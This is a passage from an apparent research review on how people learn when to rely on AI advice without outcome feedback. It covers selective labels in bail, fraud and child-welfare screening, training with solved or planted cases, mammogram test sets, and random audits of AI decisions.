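Parakh and Feigh found that defence mattered more than the timing of the attack. Players who sent defenders late and a few at a time tended to score highest, but DefenseAI recommended sending them immediately and together. A player who had followed both advisers and lost should therefore have started to overrule DefenseAI. Instead, after bad games, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same approach to defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players corrected the wrong decision and blamed the wrong adviser. They suggest that players felt short of defenders and held aircraft back from the attack to compensate.

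Players also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins. With milder results, the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence on blame is indirect because Parakh and Feigh inferred it from what players changed. After each game, they asked players which adviser had made bad suggestions, but they did not analyse the answers. A player might attack later because they distrust OffenseAI, want a reserve, or want to try something new. The right correction is also uncertain, since Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores in these games and did not prove that it was optimal.

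Their statistics raise another doubt. The larger of their two tests on attack timing, converted back into counts, covers 47 pairs of consecutive games. Players who attacked early in the first game of a pair had a bad score in 16 of 24 cases, compared with 6 of 23 for those who attacked late. The counts appear to include players who kept the same timing, so the test seems to reflect this difference rather than how often players switched. If early attacks did go with bad scores this often, attacking later was a reasonable response to losing. Differences in difficulty or defence might explain the pattern, but players could not easily have separated those causes either.

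The study also cannot isolate the effect of delay, because no group received immediate feedback on each decision. Players may have made the same mistakes because of time pressure, changing difficulty or having two advisers at once. They also got some feedback during play, since a running score for both sides stayed on the screen and they could often see a heavy defeat coming, but they had no way to connect the damage to a particular decision. To measure how much that matters, researchers would need to randomly assign some players to learn, after each decision, how much it had helped or hurt them.

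## Bail, fraud and child protection, where only some outcomes are seen

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court, whereas a mammogram reader who misses a cancer may find out years later. The judge can't find out because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date. In jobs like the judge's, what people can learn about an AI depends on their decisions, which depend partly on the AI.

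### When the decision hides the outcome

For bail, *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) writes the problem down roughly as follows. Let *a* be 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not, and let *y* be 1 if a released defendant returns to court and 0 if not. Then:

- if *a* = 1, the record shows *y*;
- if *a* = 0, the record shows nothing.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this as the selective labels problem in 2017, with bail as their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set a bail amount instead of simply releasing or detaining the defendant. Whether anyone sees the outcome then depends partly on whether the defendant can pay.

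Because of the gap in the record, a judge's mistake is visible only when the judge releases someone who then fails to return. If the judge detains someone who would have returned, the case looks exactly like a justified detention.

Researchers can partly get round this by comparing judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes bail research that relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues took this approach in a 2018 study. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 12 of those 80 fail to return. A researcher can remove the 10 defendants that an algorithm rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, then count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. If 8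 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. This method can show what would happen with more detention but not with less, because nobody knows how the 10 people the lenient judge detained would have behaved.

Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating a case as a bad risk if experts consistently judge it to be one. That may be reasonable when the experts are good, but an AI trained this way will learn any mistake they all share.

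These are tools for researchers with data on many judges. A single judge sees only the people he or she released.

### A fraud example

Suppose a bank's AI checks 1,000 payments. It flags 100, of which 60 are fraudulent and 40 genuine, and clears the other 900, of which 10 are fraudulent. It has made 50 errors. Staff block every flagged payment without investigating. They learn about the 10 missed frauds when customers report them, but they never learn about the 40 false alarms. If they count every blocked payment as a success, they will think the AI is right 99% of the time, when it is actually right 95% of the time.

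A much worse AI could leave the same records:

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged payments that are fraudulent | 60 | 5 |
| Flagged payments that are genuine | 40 | 95 |
| Cleared payments that are fraudulent | 10 | 10 |
| Total errors | 50 | 105 |
| Errors that staff see | 10 | 10 |

Staff who block everything cannot tell which of the two they have, however long they work with it. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that without some assumption linking known outcomes to unknown ones, the same records are compatible with every current automatic decision being right and with every one being wrong. Deng's proposal relies on checking some payments at random.

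Some customers complain when the bank blocks a genuine payment, so the bank learns of some false alarms. But others just use a different card, and a complaint doesn't prove that the payment was genuine, because a fraudster can complain too.

Following the AI's advice to block a payment therefore hides any evidence that the advice was wrong. Overriding the advice produces evidence, but from an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the AI flags 100 payments, of which 60 are fraudulent. Staff let through the 20 that look most innocent, and 18 of them turn out to be genuine. Judging by those 20, the AI's flags are right 10% of the time, although the true figure is 60%. The 80 blocked payments include another 22 false alarms that nobody will discover. A bank that follows every flag could therefore trust the AI too much, while a bank that overrides some could trust it too little, even with the same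 AI and the same payments.

### Decisions that confirm themselves

In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued that people can stay confident in poor judgment because they see how the candidates they accepted turn out, but not the ones they rejected. If most candidates would do well anyway, almost any way of choosing will look good.

Suppose 85% of defendants would return to court if released on bail. A judge who releases half of them by tossing a coin will see about 85% of that half return, and may take this as a sign of skill at spotting reliable people. The judge cannot see that the detained half would have returned at the same rate. If the judge instead followed an AI that recommended release at random, the AI would seem just as skilled.

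Decisions can also change the outcome, as with the physician who spread typhoid while diagnosing it. Some child-protection agencies use an AI that predicts whether they will remove a child from home within two years. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), outcomes such as foster placement are observed only for cases that the agency investigates. A worker who orders an investigation because of a high score therefore makes the predicted removal possible, while overriding the score makes it less likely. A worker quoted in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) recognized this problem, saying "we're the only ones that can remove the children". If removals follow high scores, the scores may identify children in danger, bring about the interventions they predict, or do both.

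### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

If people need to see outcomes to learn when an AI errs, those who rarely see outcomes should be bad at judging when to rely on it. Child protection is a real test of this because researchers have studied the same kind of tool in several American counties.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the agency should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. As Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, the first version predicted the risk that someone would report the child again if the agency did not investigate and the risk of foster placement if it did, then displayed the higher score. The developers had to train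 the first model on cases that staff had decided not to investigate and the second on cases they had sent for investigation, so selective labels affected the tool as well as its users.

On this hotline, staff learn the outcome by investigating. Staff who follow a high score can therefore discover a false alarm, but those who follow a low score may not learn that a child was in danger. Staff did hear about some false alarms. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that caseworkers had complained about investigations ordered only because of a high score. A missed case comes to light only if somebody reports the family again or the child suffers visible harm. Missed cases are not rare. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculated from Californian records for 2014 to 2019 that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report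 that nobody investigated.

A software fault let researchers see whether staff followed the Allegheny tool when it was wrong. Some database queries returned zero instead of a family's real history, so the displayed score was sometimes too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done, using 11,802 reports.

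Staff often acted as if they had seen the correct score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. The tool labelled an investigation "mandatory" in the most serious cases, those with a foster-placement score of 18 or more, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one. They investigated 66% of cases with this label, but 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. When a case lacked the label only because of the fault, staff were about as likely to investigate as when the label was there.

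They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Inflated scores below the top of the scale made little difference to how often they investigated, but they still investigated more than half of the cases falsely labeled "mandatory". Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a correct score just under 18 is still high.

Staff did not ignore the tool, although a worker who ignored it and just read the family's records would have produced much the same pattern. After the tool arrived, staff investigated 71% of families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, up from 58% before, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%.

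De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from the score that the model should have produced, regardless of what happened to the child. They also found that, among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the staff's judgment, but it covers only families that the staff chose to investigate, and the colleagues who decided whether to open a case may have reasoned in the same way.

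Outcome feedback can hardly explain the overrides. Staff had heard the call and could look up the same records that the faulty queries had misread, and many had made these decisions before the tool existed. They were more like the lung radiologists who checked an AI mark by scrolling through the scan than like players learning an error boundary from their losses. This kind of checking works for errors that contradict information the worker can see. It would not reveal, for instance, that the model underestimates the danger to a certain kind of family whose records and phone call both look harmless.

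### What the workers learned instead

Kawakami and colleagues visited the same hotline about five years after it adopted the tool. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and concluded that staff seldom got feedback on their decisions or on what happened afterwards.

Staff learned mostly about the scores. They held informal contests to guess the score before running the tool, and some ran it with and without a particular relative to see how much the score changed. Many of their conclusions were right, such as that repeated reports raise the score, but others were wrong. They believed that every extra person in a report raised the score, although extra children lowered it. The agency had deliberately told them little about how the model worked because it feared they would manipulate what they entered. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 for no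 apparent reason.

Staff could not learn from any of this how often the tool was right. A person can become very good at predicting a score without learning whether high-scoring children come to harm. Staff judged whether a score was "too high" or "too low" by comparing it with their own reading of the case, which is the agreement heuristic informed by some professional knowledge. For example, they knew that feuding parents may report each other repeatedly, and they discounted high scores that seemed to come from this.

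Staff did get regular feedback on how often they overrode the mandatory label, in monthly meetings held by an analytics team. Some said they occasionally went along with the tool against their own judgment to avoid criticism. When staff used a comment box to question a score, the replies tended to explain why the score was right. Staff could learn from this how the organisation viewed overrides, but not which ones had been mistakes. Over time, this could lead them to rely more on the tool whether or not that was justified, and some believed they disagreed with it less than they used to.

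Self-reports are also a poor guide to reliance. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendations, but the researchers then watched the screener switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score that was still below the mandatory level.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of recorded team discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. In some of these discussions, the team had access to a similar tool. Nobody questioned the score when it matched the team's view, but when it didn't, the team usually looked for a flaw in the tool. High scores changed only two decisions.

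Some of the team's explanations were correct. The tool did leave out the current allegation, so a low score for a child with a fresh injury and no history meant little. But workers also attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which the model did not use. If a team can always find a reason why the tool was wrong, it will never learn from a disagreement that its own judgment was mistaken. The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, and people who know researchers are filming them may behave differently.

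### Judging the decisions by hospital records

So far the evidence suggests that workers who don't see outcomes can resist some of the tool's errors, but not that they make good decisions with it. To find that out, researchers need an outcome they can see for every child, whether or not the agency investigated. Grimon and Mills used hospital records for this.

The trial took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. For roughly half of the households, chosen at random, the teams that screened reports could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home. They consulted it in at least 73% of these cases. Children in this group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds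 of admission linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group, a difference that is just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Oddly, the teams did not investigate more high-scoring children than before. They investigated about as many families in total, but chose different ones. Grimon and Mills think that the score worked as a quick summary of a family's history, which let the teams concentrate on the new allegation and on what had recently changed at home. Notes from the discussions fit this explanation. If it is right, the usual measures of reliance would miss the benefit, because final decisions did not move towards the AI's scores.

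Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, which would be complementarity without systematic outcome feedback. This result is weaker than the comparison with unaided workers because they had to infer how the tool would have performed alone. The law did not allow a group in which the tool made the decisions by itself.

The benefit also did not seem to depend on experience. It was about the same size in each of the first three quarters of the trial, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out learning. Unlike most participants in experiments, the workers had information that the model did not, above all the allegation itself, and their training had covered what the score left out. They therefore knew part of the error boundary before they started, whereas Marvin's players could discover it only by losing money.

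The timing of the score may explain why it apparently had more effect in this county than in Douglas County. Teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deciding. Teams in Douglas County were told to form an initial view first, as participants are in most experiments. People who have already committed to a view may be quicker to explain a score away. The counties also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

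These results seem inconsistent with the claim that reliance must be poor without feedback. They do not show that feedback would be useless, because no group of workers received it.

In child protection, it is also unclear what counts as a good decision. Cheng and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool predicted its target outcomes, such as removal within two years, better than staff did, but staff were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. The rate at which staff investigated Black children was 9 percentage points higher than the rate for white children, and the gap would have been 20 points if they had followed the tool alone. Whether those overrides were correct depends on what would have happened to children whose families nobody visited. Feedback based only on later removals would teach staff to predict removals rather than judge a child's current safety.

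### How fast could anyone learn?

These studies describe people who mostly had to manage without outcomes. A recent theoretical paper looks at the opposite extreme and asks how quickly an ideal learner could work out when to follow an AI if every outcome were visible. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez study a sequence of *T* yes-or-no decisions. At each one:

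1. The person has some confidence *h* that the answer is yes, at one of *m* levels, such as "low" or "very high".
2. The AI shows its own confidence *b* that the answer is yes, at one of *k* levels.
3. The person chooses an action.
4. The person learns the true answer *y*, whatever they chose.

The last step is the full-feedback assumption, which holds that someone who knows *y* can work out what either action would have earned. They therefore learn as much from each decision as if they had tried both actions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive. The results will show whether the infection resists treatment, whatever the doctor prescribed.

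They measure learning by regret, as in the assembly-line game, but add it up over all *T* decisions. Without further assumptions, the learner has to find the best action for each of the *m* × *k* combinations of confidence separately. Whatever method the learner uses, there are situations in which total regret grows at least in proportion to

√(*m* × *k* × *T*).

Things get easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned. Perfect alignment means that whenever the person and the AI are both at least as confident in "yes" in one group of cases as in another, "yes" is at least as likely to be true there. The best policy then has a simple form. For each level of the person's own confidence there is a cut-off, and the person should act on "yes" whenever the AI's confidence is above it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe a method whose total regret grows no faster than

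√(*m* × *T* × log *T*).

The formula no longer includes *k*, the number of AI confidence levels. If a person has 4 levels of confidence and the AI reports whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 404 combinations but only 4 cut-offs to learn. Each outcome also helps to test every possible cut-off for the person's confidence level in that decision, because the learner can calculate what each cut-off would have earned. When *m* is small enough relative to *T*, a sharper version of the result removes *m* as well. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how regret grows but cannot be used to work out how many decisions a doctor or judge would need.

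Alignment is not the same as accuracy. The reversed signal in the dot task was very informative but not aligned, because a correct answer was less likely when the AI's confidence was higher. People also found this signal the hardest to learn.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea on data from two earlier studies, one with a card game and one with four tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Alignment was imperfect in these data, but methods that assumed it still had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately. The exception was the task of guessing people's incomes, where the chance of "yes" did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. The learners were computer programs working through recorded answers, so the tests show what could be learned from the data but not how fast people learn.

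With selective labels, the fourth step fails whenever the person's action hides the outcome. The first formula still applies, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment can speed up learning in this case, a problem they call significantly harder.

A judge deciding bail learns whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them. Suppose the judge sees an AI's estimate of the chance that a defendant will return, and the best policy is to release everyone above 60%. A judge who starts with a cut-off of 40% will release too many people, see some of them fail to return, and have reason to raise the cut-off. A judge who starts at 80% sees outcomes only for defendants above 80%. Most of them return, which seems to confirm the policy. The judge never learns whether defendants between 60% and 80% would have returned, and so gets no evidence that the cut-off is too strict.

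Alignment does not solve this. It implies that defendants at 70% are no more likely to return than those at 80%, so the outcomes the judge sees put an upper limit on the return rate below the cut-off, but no lower limit. If 95% of the released defendants come back, the rate for those at 70% could be 90% or 10%. To find out, the judge would have to release some people whom the current policy would detain.

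## Training sets, planted cases and audits as substitutes for outcome feedback

Many organisations can get cases with known answers without the risk a judge takes by releasing more defendants. They can train staff on old cases whose outcomes are now known, slip such cases into live work, or investigate a random sample of current decisions.

### Training on solved cases

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that workers would get feedback in training but not on the job. Their participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages, either by writing an answer or by pressing a button to let a simulated AI answer. The researchers sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as films and soccer, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

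Participants trained on nine questions, each from a different topic. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting passages, and wrote a lesson about when to use the AI. They then answered 15 questions without feedback. The AI's answers stayed hidden, but participants could reread their lessons. A comparison group had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Each group had 50 people.

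The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Trained participants averaged 58.2 and the comparison group 57.6. Training helped people recognise questions they could answer themselves. On the questions they chose to answer, trained participants scored 67.6, compared with 57.6 for the comparison group. But when they let the AI answer, they scored 50.7, compared with 57.8 for the comparison group, perhaps because they could not see its answer in advance.

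Only 25 of the 50 trained participants wrote the right lessons, even though the error boundary had no exceptions. Others drew lessons that were too narrow or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. Participants with the right lessons scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5, though the first group may also have been more careful in general.

Two of the 11 topics never came up in training. When participants left questions on those topics to the AI, they scored 43, compared with 51 on the topics they had practised. There were too few such questions to rule out chance, but people are unlikely to learn the AI's full error boundary from training cases that omit part of it.

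A later experiment told people when to rely on the AI instead of asking them to work it out. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used an algorithm to find groups of cases where people had relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group. In each lesson, trainees judged one case and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the group's description, how accurate people and the AI were on such cases, and advice on whether to use the AI for them. Trainees repeated the lessons they got wrong.

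The researchers tested this on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after examples and feedback only | 80.4% | – |
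| People with AI and on-screen recommendations, no training | 81.4% | 69.8% |

In the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and people and AI together did better than either alone. Everyone, including the untrained group, had already read the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image, such as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. The lessons therefore gave a benefit that these figures alone had not. The role of the verbal descriptions is less clear. Trainees who got only examples and feedback, on cases that another algorithm had picked, scored only 2.2 points lower, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points.

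The lessons had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5's explanations often indicated uncertainty, so people already had a clue about when to doubt it. Recommendations without training did not significantly help on either task.

This kind of training can teach people when an AI errs, but it takes work to prepare. The organisation needs cases with known answers that the developers did not use to build the AI, because an AI usually does better on cases it has learned from. It also needs records of people doing the task with and without the AI. For the traffic-light task, these records came from 25 people. After an update that changes where the AI errs, the organisation has to find the problem cases again and retrain everyone.

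### A training set with too many errors

In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They judged ten reviews with an AI's advice, did eight training tasks, and then judged ten more. In training, three groups looked for mistakes in the AI's advice and in the highlighted words that explained it, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Nobody got feedback on the other 20 reviews.

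The researchers expected this debugging exercise to improve reliance, but the groups that did it got worse:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

The exercise may not have caused this, because He and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the changes across all four groups, including the control group. They suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it, but the choice of training cases offers a simpler explanation. The AI was right on 8 of every 10 ordinary reviews but only 4 of the 8 training reviews, because the researchers wanted a balance of right and wrong advice. Participants learned whether the AI was right only on those eight reviews, so anyone who took them as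 typical would have concluded that it was no better than chance.

Participants in the debugging groups underestimated the AI's accuracy both before and after the exercise, when they thought it was right on about six of every ten reviews. A training set full of errors quickly shows trainees when an AI fails, without making them sit through many correct answers. But it gives them a false impression of how often the AI fails unless the trainer also states the real error rate.

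### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners get very little feedback because almost no bag contains a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or explosive to the scan of a real passenger's bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots the planted threat learns immediately that it was artificial. The system also records each screener's detection rate, and screeners who fall below a set standard in a month must take remedial training.

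Planted threats could help by giving screeners feedback, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* also credits with motivating them. They could also help without feedback, by making threats less rare. When threats are rare, people more readily decide that a bag is safe and so miss more threats. One of the four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests whether planted targets need feedback to be useful. If screeners detect more threats after an airport starts using planted ones, that does not by itself show that feedback was the reason.

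Threat image projection also tests the screener, not an AI. To teach people when an AI errs, an organisation would have to plant cases that the AI gets wrong, show the AI's actual verdict, and afterwards reveal the AI's error and any the person made. For example, a breast screening service could take old mammograms in which the AI had missed a known cancer and plant one in every 200 readings. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would then see 25 of the AI's misses annually, instead of waiting about eight years to see 25 visible interval cancers.

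The extra reading would add only 0.5% to the reader's workload, but the service would need a reliable way to stop a planted cancer from triggering the recall of a real woman. Readers would also need to know that the service chose the planted cases because the AI failed on them. Otherwise they would mistake those cases for typical ones, as someone might with He's eight training reviews.

Planted cases can fail in other ways too. If artificial threats look slightly different from real ones, screeners may get better at finding only the artificial ones. And if the supplier updates the AI, a library of its old errors will contain none of its new ones. The service can run the new version on the stored cases and remove those the AI now gets right, but this won't reveal new kinds of error.

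### Test sets for mammogram readers

Mammogram readers can also practise outside live work, on sets of old mammograms with known outcomes. *Look how far we have come* describes the need for such test sets. In high-income countries, about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and it can take several years to collect enough data to judge a reader's performance. A test set with 20 cancers contains as many cancers as a reader would see in about 1,300 to 2,500 ordinary screening mammograms.

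*Radiologist Self-training* describes the BREAST test sets, which show readers where each cancer was and how their scores compare with those of other radiologists. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* links a test set with immediate feedback to better detection of certain kinds of lesion, but notes that it is hard to tell which parts of such training produce its effects. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, an observational study, links test scores to how readers develop in real screening. This supports using the sets to identify readers who need help, but it cannot show that taking the tests made anyone better.

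Test scores also vary with the setting. In one group of radiologists in *Radiologist Self-training*, those who took the tests at their own clinics correctly cleared 79.3% of the healthy cases, compared with 73.3% for those at workshops. The share of cancers found was almost the same (74.5% at clinics and 73.5% at workshops). The clinics may have offered better conditions, or different kinds of radiologists may have chosen each setting.

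These sets teach people to read mammograms. A service could add an AI's marks to them, but cancer is much more common in the sets than in real screening, so readers would learn to overestimate how often a marked case has cancer. Suppose an AI marks 90% of mammograms with cancer and 30% of those without. In a test set of 20 mammograms with cancer and 40 without, it marks 18 cancers and 12 healthy cases, so 60% of the marked cases have cancer. In real screening, where about 11 in 1,000 women have cancer, about 3% of the marked cases do.

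A reader who learned from the test set that most of the AI's marks are right would recall far too many women in real screening. Learning what false marks tend to look like, for instance that the AI often marks harmless calcium deposits, could help in both settings, provided the healthy cases in the test set resembled those in real screening.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit uses real, current cases, so it avoids the problem of artificial or outdated ones. Someone investigates a random sample of decisions thoroughly enough to establish the right answer. If the AI is right on a share *p* of cases and the auditor checks *n* of them, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is

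√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 200 audited cases and a measured accuracy of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 98%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many audits, or 800.

An audit of 200 cases can estimate the AI's overall error rate fairly well, but it will find only about ten errors, which is too few to show reliably which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2.5% of common cases, which make up 80% of the work, and on 15% of unusual ones. On average, the audit would find 4 errors in 160 common cases and 6 in 40 unusual ones. The gap of 12.5 percentage points is just over twice its standard error of 5.8 points, so an auditor who already suspected that the AI did worse on unusual cases could probably confirm it. An auditor who had no such suspicion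 and tested ten unrelated features would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference significant at the 5% level by luck.

If the auditor deliberately samples 100 cases of each type and weights the results by how common each type is, the standard error of the gap falls to 3.9 points, and that of the overall accuracy falls slightly, to 1.4.

Audits can also reveal the false alarms that a bank misses when it blocks every flagged payment. The two fraud AIs left identical records, although 40 of the 100 payments flagged by the first were genuine, compared with 95 for the second. Investigating 20 flagged payments at random from each AI would turn up about 8 genuine ones for the first and 19 for the second, which would make the AIs easy to tell apart. The bank can do this because it can ask customers about blocked payments, but a random audit of bail decisions would require releasing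 people at random.

### Audits that grow old

In August 2026, Deng proposed a rule for when a bank may let an AI approve or block payments without review. Analysts audit a random share of the automated payments, and the bank allows automation only where

upper limit on the error rate + allowance for change × average age of the audits ≤ highest acceptable error rate.

The upper limit allows for sampling error, and the second term allows for fraud having become more common since the auditors drew their sample. Banks have to choose the size of the second term themselves, because past data cannot determine it.

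In the simplest case, where the audits find no errors, a bank needs 149 of them to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, since 0.98^149 ≈ 0.05. If it allows for a rise of 1 percentage point since the audits, it needs 299, because it must establish that the rate was below 1% at the time. If it allows for a rise of 2 points, no number of old audits is enough. Deng's own rule is stricter because it covers many possible cut-offs and days at once.

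In one of Deng's examples, a bank limits fraud among automatically approved online payments to 2%. Its 6,643 audits had found 85 errors (1.3%), and the upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%. With no allowance for change, the rule let the AI approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they examined 24% of all payments. Of the payments the AI approved, 1.5% were fraudulent.

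The audits were 15 days old on average. If the bank had allowed for fraud rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, it would have added 0.15 points to the 1.906%, for a total of about 2.06%. It would then have had to let the AI approve only payments with lower fraud scores.

Audits use up the staff time that automation is supposed to save, so more auditing is not always better. For the same kind of payments, with answers arriving after three days, staff had to examine 27% of payments when they audited 5% of the automated ones. Auditing 10% lowered that share to 23%, because the better evidence justified more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%.

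Deng simulated the audits on historical data, so these figures do not account for real analysts' mistakes or queues. The proposal mainly helps managers decide how much to automate. Auditing each range of fraud scores separately gives a rough idea of where the AI errs, but analysts would learn about particular kinds of error only if the bank shared the audited cases with them.

Audits can detect a change in an AI's accuracy, but slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, an organisation needs about 430 audited cases from before the change and 430 from after it. At 20 audits a week, collecting the second set would take five months.

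### After the feedback stops

Training with known answers assumes that people will keep using what they learned once the answers stop. Few experiments test whether this holds for reliance on AI. A direct test would train everyone with feedback, then stop the feedback for a random half. Li's, Fogliato's and He's experiments and Mozannar's first one all stopped it for everyone, so they can't separate the effect of losing feedback from the effect of time or practice.

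The experiments do show that some effects of feedback last at least a few minutes after the feedback ends. In Fogliato's experiment, for instance, seeing outcomes still lowered some people's reliance on the AI after the outcomes were no longer shown.

Some researchers withdraw feedback to keep reliance stable. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants practised solving mazes with an AI and learned immediately whether they were right. The researchers then removed the feedback so that people's judgments of the AI would not change during the main task. Removing it would prevent such changes if people learned only from outcomes, as in the dot-task model, but people can also judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Reliance learned from feedback might therefore still drift, and the maze experiment did not test for that.

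Another experiment withdrew both the feedback and the AI. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, re-analysed data that Cabitza and Vicente had collected from medical students on a simulated diagnostic task. The students first worked with an AI. One group got its advice alone, another also saw its confidence, and a third learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. All of them then diagnosed 70 cases unaided, 30 of which depended on a rule that nobody had told them:

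| Share correct without AI or feedback | Advice only | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-rule cases (30) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Other cases (40) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All cases (70) | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

The feedback group did better on the hidden-rule cases, so something carried over, but the right answer to every one of those cases was "positive". Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that students who had become more inclined to say "positive" would also have scored higher on them, and the group's lower score on the other cases fits that explanation. The researchers had also assigned students to groups by month of birth rather than at random. Since the students no longer had the AI, the results concern what they had learned about diagnosis, not whether they would still have known when to trust the AI.

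Studies have followed people for longer after training in a related skill, judging whether claims are true. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) reviews research on training people to resist false claims. In the studies that measured how long the benefits lasted, they faded within weeks or months. But people who learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, from school lessons or a podcast, still benefited a year later. Explicit rules about when an AI errs might help for as long, but an update to the AI could make them wrong long before people forget them.
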